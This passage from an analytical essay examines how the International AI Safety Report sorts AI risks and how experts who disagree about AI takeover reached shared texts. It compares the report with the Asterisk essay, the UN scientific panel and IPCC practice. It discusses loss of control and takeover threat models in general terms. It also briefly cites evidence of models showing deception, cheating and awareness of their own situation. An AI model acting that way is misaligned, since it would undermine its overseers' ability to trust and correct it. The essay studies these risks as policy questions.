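Other experts with opposing views have written a joint text that does make recommendations. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, and another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. In their guide later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

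Both groups nevertheless contributed to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The article grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This fits the 2023 collaboration, in which questions about the years before 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

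The essay lists eleven points of agreement and, for many of them, explains where the two groups still differ. The table gives four examples. "Strong AGI" here means systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both groups accept | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | If people developed and deployed it within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* group's median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need slow feedback from the real world |
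| Benchmarks | AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much this shows about AI's ability to do whole jobs |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other ways of controlling AI will still work on systems far more capable than people |
| AI that does AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause an explosion in capabilities or run into other limits |

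Both groups agree on several policies that a list of risk categories does not settle. They say that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also want to require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A government could turn these points into law without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

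The essay also makes one of the views easier to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. People can use the category of malfunctions without accepting any such condition, and they could use it equally well whether or not AI escaped control.

Six people who choose to write together can go further than a hundred contributors working under a mandate from governments. But the six give no probability of an AI takeover, don't say how to divide a budget and don't discuss open-weight models, so the two invented readers could both sign the essay and still spend their money in opposite ways. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also looks for shared ground, but at a more general level. It argues that people need to keep meaningful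 agency as they live alongside AI, and that competing powers need enough stability to make this possible. Both camps could probably accept these aims, but the aims rule out less than a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons does.

A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. The opponents who wrote the Asterisk essay together all expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. According to the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by December 2026 AI results had helped to resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. The shared forecast already looks too cautious. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, though, so Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that the real world will slow AI down in other fields.

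The two groups said they were still working on measurements that would show early which of the futures they describe is happening. The 2023 collaboration suggests this will be difficult, because its participants spent weeks looking for questions that could give such early evidence, and one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

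## Whether the categories produced the agreement, and what it cost

The three categories may explain why Hinton and Narayanan have both advised on the last two editions of the International AI Safety Report. Sorting risks by cause could let experts who disagree about AI takeover agree on the report's structure, because nobody has to accept a heading called "takeover". But the text had several other features that made it easy to contribute to, and other groups have reached agreement without dividing risks this way.

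### What the chair and writers have said

The chair and writers have said little in public about why they chose these categories. Bengio (2024) introduced the interim report on his website in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. He listed the three categories and the risks in each, but gave no reason for dividing them that way.

Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, came closest to giving an explanation on a podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), he said the writers had adopted "a pretty common framework in AI risk management" and called systemic risks "a bit fuzzier" than the other two categories.

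Clare was describing a convention, which is consistent with the use of similar divisions in the UK government's discussion paper and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay before then. Neither Clare nor Bengio said that anyone chose the categories to bring opposing camps together, so the claim that the categories made the agreement possible is an interpretation.

A familiar scheme can still make agreement easier, because contributors don't have to settle the headings before starting on the content. But any other familiar scheme would have the same advantage.

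### Rival explanations

At least six other features could explain why experts with opposing views worked on the same text:

- **A government mandate.** Governments had asked for the text, so somebody was going to write it whatever its headings were. Clare recalled that views at the Bletchley summit ranged from "very hyped-up" to "very Doom-focused", with little consensus about what the technology could do. The governments wanted shared evidence before they made decisions.
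- **The chair's final say.** Bengio chooses the senior advisers, and the writers work under contract to Mila, his research institute. Casper said that the writers did not have to accept feedback from governments or industry, and that one prominent AI organisation failed to get a paragraph changed. Bengio can therefore finish the text without everyone's agreement.
- **Disclaimers.** Contributors do not have to endorse what the text says.
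- **No policy advice.** Bengio wrote in 2024 that the interim report made no recommendations, "as requested". Contributors could leave their disagreements about regulation aside.
- **A wide list of topics.** The interim report covered risks from biased outputs to loss of control, so most experts could find their own concerns in it.
- **A small circle.** The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute that studies international affairs, described the project as having a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate. A small group has fewer people to satisfy.

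Several of these explanations could be true together, but they lead to different expectations. If the mandate and the chair's authority were the main reasons for the agreement, the same experts would probably have contributed to a text with other headings. If dividing the risks by cause was essential, texts that sort risks differently, or not at all, should fail to bring together sceptics and people who fear a takeover.

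### Agreement in other joint texts

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't explain how extinction would happen, so people who feared an engineered virus and people who feared an AI takeover could both sign it.

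The 2023 statement did not win over the sceptics. Narayanan replied with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. Yet Narayanan went on advising on a text that has a section on loss of control. The type of claim explains this better than the headings do. Signers of the statement had to agree that extinction from AI is a priority, and no way of sorting the risks would have won over someone who rejected that. Readers of the section on loss of control only have to agree that experts dispute the risk.

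The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is a closer comparison. The United Nations General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Two members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel published its Preliminary Report in July, three months after it first met.

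The panel sorts its findings into seven domains, most of which are areas of life or policy:

1. The science of AI and its likely development
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, personal flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

This arrangement groups risks almost without regard to cause. The domain on security and the environment includes cyberattacks, electronic waste and loss of control, which the sorting test would put in three different groups. Within that domain, the panel describes bias, deception and loss of control together as alignment problems.

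The panel also claims more agreement than Bengio and his co-writers do. According to its disclaimer, the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point. The members did not use the three categories, but they accepted the summary's warnings that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

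The comparison is limited because the panel had an earlier consensus to build on. It relies on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for some of its points, including the evidence dilemma. Its members may also have had less disagreement to overcome, but the member list gives their names and countries, not their views on AI takeover. The panel also shares several of the features listed above: it has a mandate from governments and does not prescribe policies. Its founding resolution excludes military uses of AI, which removed another possible source of conflict.

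The co-chairs could also express stronger views outside the joint text. In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said the risks to "our species" were too high. They published a separate personal message too. A joint text is easier to accept if its most worried contributors can say more elsewhere, as Bengio did in his speech to the Security Council.

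*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers many of the same risks as the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They sorted research by the stage at which it would help: assessing risks, developing systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient. A guide for policymakers arranges the same research into seven policy areas. One is loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development, so the contributors did not need a milder heading for loss of control.

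Contributors explained their cooperation by what they call areas of mutual interest, kinds of research that competitors can share without giving up much, just as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. This explains how rival companies and countries can agree, but it is less relevant to sceptics. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is among the contributors, and people who doubt that AI could escape control have less reason to attend a meeting about how to prevent it.

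The most useful comparison is the Asterisk essay of November 2025, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with people who think AI might take over. The group arranged its points of agreement by subject rather than by cause, and all of them endorsed the result.

| Text | Who took part | What their names mean | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | More than 100 experts, including both camps | They contributed | Risks by cause |
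| Statement on extinction, 2023 | Scientists and heads of AI companies; Narayanan objected | They agree with it | One sentence |
| Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | They broadly agree, though not on every point | Seven domains |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | More than 100 people, including employees of rival companies | They contributed to a text meant to reflect broad consensus | Stages of response |
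| Asterisk essay, 2025 | Six people, including both camps | They agree with it | Eleven points by subject |

The Asterisk essay shows that sceptics and people who fear a takeover can agree without dividing risks by cause, but not that the division was useless in a much larger project. Six people can negotiate every sentence, but a hundred need to share out the work, which separate headings make easier. The seven UN domains, however, would also put job loss and loss of control under separate headings.

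A direct test would be to give experts from both camps the same sections under different headings. One version might put loss of control under malfunctions, and another might give it its own heading. If as many sceptics were willing to contribute to the second version as to the first, the choice of categories would have mattered little.

### The narrower edition of 2026

The 2026 edition no longer has sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright, which makes it a test of one of the rival explanations. If experts stayed because a wide list of topics included their own concerns, some should have left when the list became shorter.

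In his foreword, Bengio said the narrower scope followed extensive consultation, and he gave two reasons for it. Uncertainty is high at the frontier of AI capabilities, so rigorous analysis can be especially valuable there. It also helps the text complement other work, including that of the UN panel. On the podcast, Clare likewise said the focus was on systems where uncertainty may be greatest and the effects could be very severe. Casper added that there was no hard line on what belonged, and that the writers had to keep deciding what to include.

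Narayanan, Kapoor and Varoquaux all remained. Varoquaux had co-written a 2024 paper on hype, sustainability and the drawbacks of ever larger models, yet he evidently did not make a section on the environment a condition of taking part. They may have thought that the UN panel would cover the missing topics, or wanted a say in the rest. Their staying is not evidence about the three categories, which did not change.

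The UN panel has covered some of the subjects the report dropped, including AI's growing use of energy and water, threats to privacy, and poor performance in most of the world's languages. For example, machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". This coverage is the best defence of the report's narrower scope, though the panel's first report is preliminary and gives many of these subjects only a few paragraphs.

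The narrower scope also removed the section on market concentration, which was the closest to a concern of the edition's chair, Bengio. In his February 2026 interview with Transformer, he said that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to create monopolies, or politicians to hold on to power. The UN panel does cover the subject, and warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

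Some people close to the project wanted a broader view of the remaining risks. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarises a panel discussion of the 2026 edition. A speaker identified only as Alondra, probably the senior adviser Alondra Nelson, asked for more attention to lost autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion. She argued that these harms make one another worse and threaten democracy.

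The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition, and the US Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why. The interim report had used the same three categories and listed Saif M. Khan of that department as the American nominee. The categories alone are therefore not enough to secure a government's support.

### Dobbe's objection to a technical view of safety

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), one of the most detailed criticisms, appeared a week after the January 2025 edition. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise in complex systems. The field's central idea is that safety depends on the whole arrangement of machines, people, organisations and rules. Nobody can tell whether an AI model is safe by examining the model alone.

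Dobbe therefore distinguishes safety from reliability. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system may identify people with perfect reliability and still be dangerous because a government uses it to persecute them.

He thinks the 2025 glossary obscures this distinction. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, and leaves out the people who use it. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Someone who starts from these definitions will try to fix the model or filter its answers, and may overlook staff training, working procedures, or a ban on using AI for a particular task.

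Dobbe also objects to how the 2025 edition describes malfunctions. It says serious risks can arise even when users intend no harm, but does not make clear whose intentions and responsibilities matter. A patient can't be expected to know when a chatbot's medical advice is wrong, but the developer can foresee that some of it will be. Calling the harm "unintended" may shift responsibility for it from a company that could have prevented it to a user who could not. Researchers call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

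His last complaint about the categories is that Bengio and the other contributors did not say how they chose the risks or whether the list was complete. Clare's remark about a common framework explains the three headings but not why some risks got a section and others did not.

Dobbe goes well beyond criticizing the categories and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because a system meant for every purpose has no specific context in which anyone could establish its safety. He suggests that simpler systems may often be better for hospitals, power grids and similar settings.

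Defenders have some good replies. Dobbe welcomed a passage in the 2025 edition that recommends system safety methods, though he regretted that it was left out of the executive summary. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes sections on institutional challenges and on building societal resilience. Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said on the podcast that improving such safeguards always reaches a point of diminishing returns, because human and institutional failures come to dominate the risk. This is close to Dobbe's view. Dobbe also informally reviewed the 2026 edition, but we can't infer from that whether the changes satisfied him.

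These replies are stronger on the charge that the report neglects institutions than on its treatment of malfunctions. The report still discusses faulty systems in one chapter and company incentives in another. Adding a short account of who could have prevented each malfunction would address much of Dobbe's objection without changing the categories.

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to agree with him, since they also expect much of the protection against AI to come from outside the system. An expert who fears an AI takeover can accept his account of today's accidents but doubt that it covers future ones. A crew can cope with a bad forecast partly because its errors aren't meant to deceive them. An AI that worked against its overseers would put much greater strain on the people and procedures around it.

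### Too much weight or too little

Putting very different risks side by side has another drawback. The eight risk sections of the 2026 edition are between five and eight pages long, and the one on loss of control is the longest. A sceptic can complain that the risk with the least evidence of actual harm gets more space than fraud, which already costs people money. A government might conclude from the layout that the two risks are equally well established.

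Someone who fears a takeover can make the opposite complaint, that eight pages are too few for a risk that some experts think could end in human extinction. Those pages are less than a sixth of the space given to risks. Placing them after a section on unreliable chatbots may also make a takeover look like a more serious version of the same problem.

The main reply to the sceptic is that the evidence has changed. Bengio told Transformer that "we can't be in total denial about those risks", because researchers had begun to see empirical evidence of them. He was referring to early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. These are some of the abilities that a loss of control would require, so evidence of them justifies studying the risk, though it doesn't show that the abilities will combine into something people cannot stop.

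Defenders can reply to the other camp that length is a poor measure of importance, because a disputed risk takes longer to explain than a familiar one. Bengio and his co-writers also state that including a risk implies nothing about its likelihood or severity. Both points are fair, but busy policymakers may pay more attention to the layout than to the disclaimer. No number of pages could satisfy both camps, since they disagree about how serious the risk is.

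### Lessons from climate assessments

Bengio has said that the IPCC inspired the International AI Safety Report, and researchers have studied the drawbacks of consensus at the IPCC. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded a possible acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it well. The IPCC said so, but many people remembered only the numbers.

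Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, used this case to argue that seeking consensus can lead scientists to set aside the uncertainties they find hardest to quantify. The most extreme outcomes may then be overlooked even though nobody has shown that they are impossible. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that governments already had the consensus they needed about the basic science of climate change and now needed a fuller account of what might go wrong.

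In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared earlier predictions with later observations and found that scientists had tended to underestimate important effects of warming, particularly in IPCC assessments. They argued that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and so hold dramatic claims to a higher standard than reassuring ones.

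The International AI Safety Report describes the extreme outcome in its section on loss of control and says that experts disagree about it, so Oppenheimer's criticism applies only partly. The criticism has more force against the three core findings of 2026, which don't mention loss of control.

Some evidence also points to the caution that Brysse and colleagues describe. The UN panel notes that AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. But experts may underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect capabilities to grow quickly and still expect people to stay in control.

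Another weakness in the comparison with climate science is that AI companies can profit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. The UN panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI. A sceptic can argue that the incentive to exaggerate pushes experts towards drama. Someone who fears a takeover can answer that the same companies also profit when governments think the dangers are small. It is hard to tell which pressure is stronger without a record of past predictions like the one Brysse and colleagues used.

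The Carnegie Endowment defended consensus, arguing from the experience of climate change that a shared, scientific picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action. Governments can more easily ignore a hundred experts who each publish a separate assessment than a hundred who publish one together.

The IPCC has also included extreme outcomes in a consensus report. Its 2021 assessment gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Bengio and his co-writers could describe a worst case for AI in a similar way, but they would find it harder. Climate scientists could name the physical process that worried them and estimate how far the sea might rise, while AI experts still disagree about whether the process that would lead to a takeover exists.
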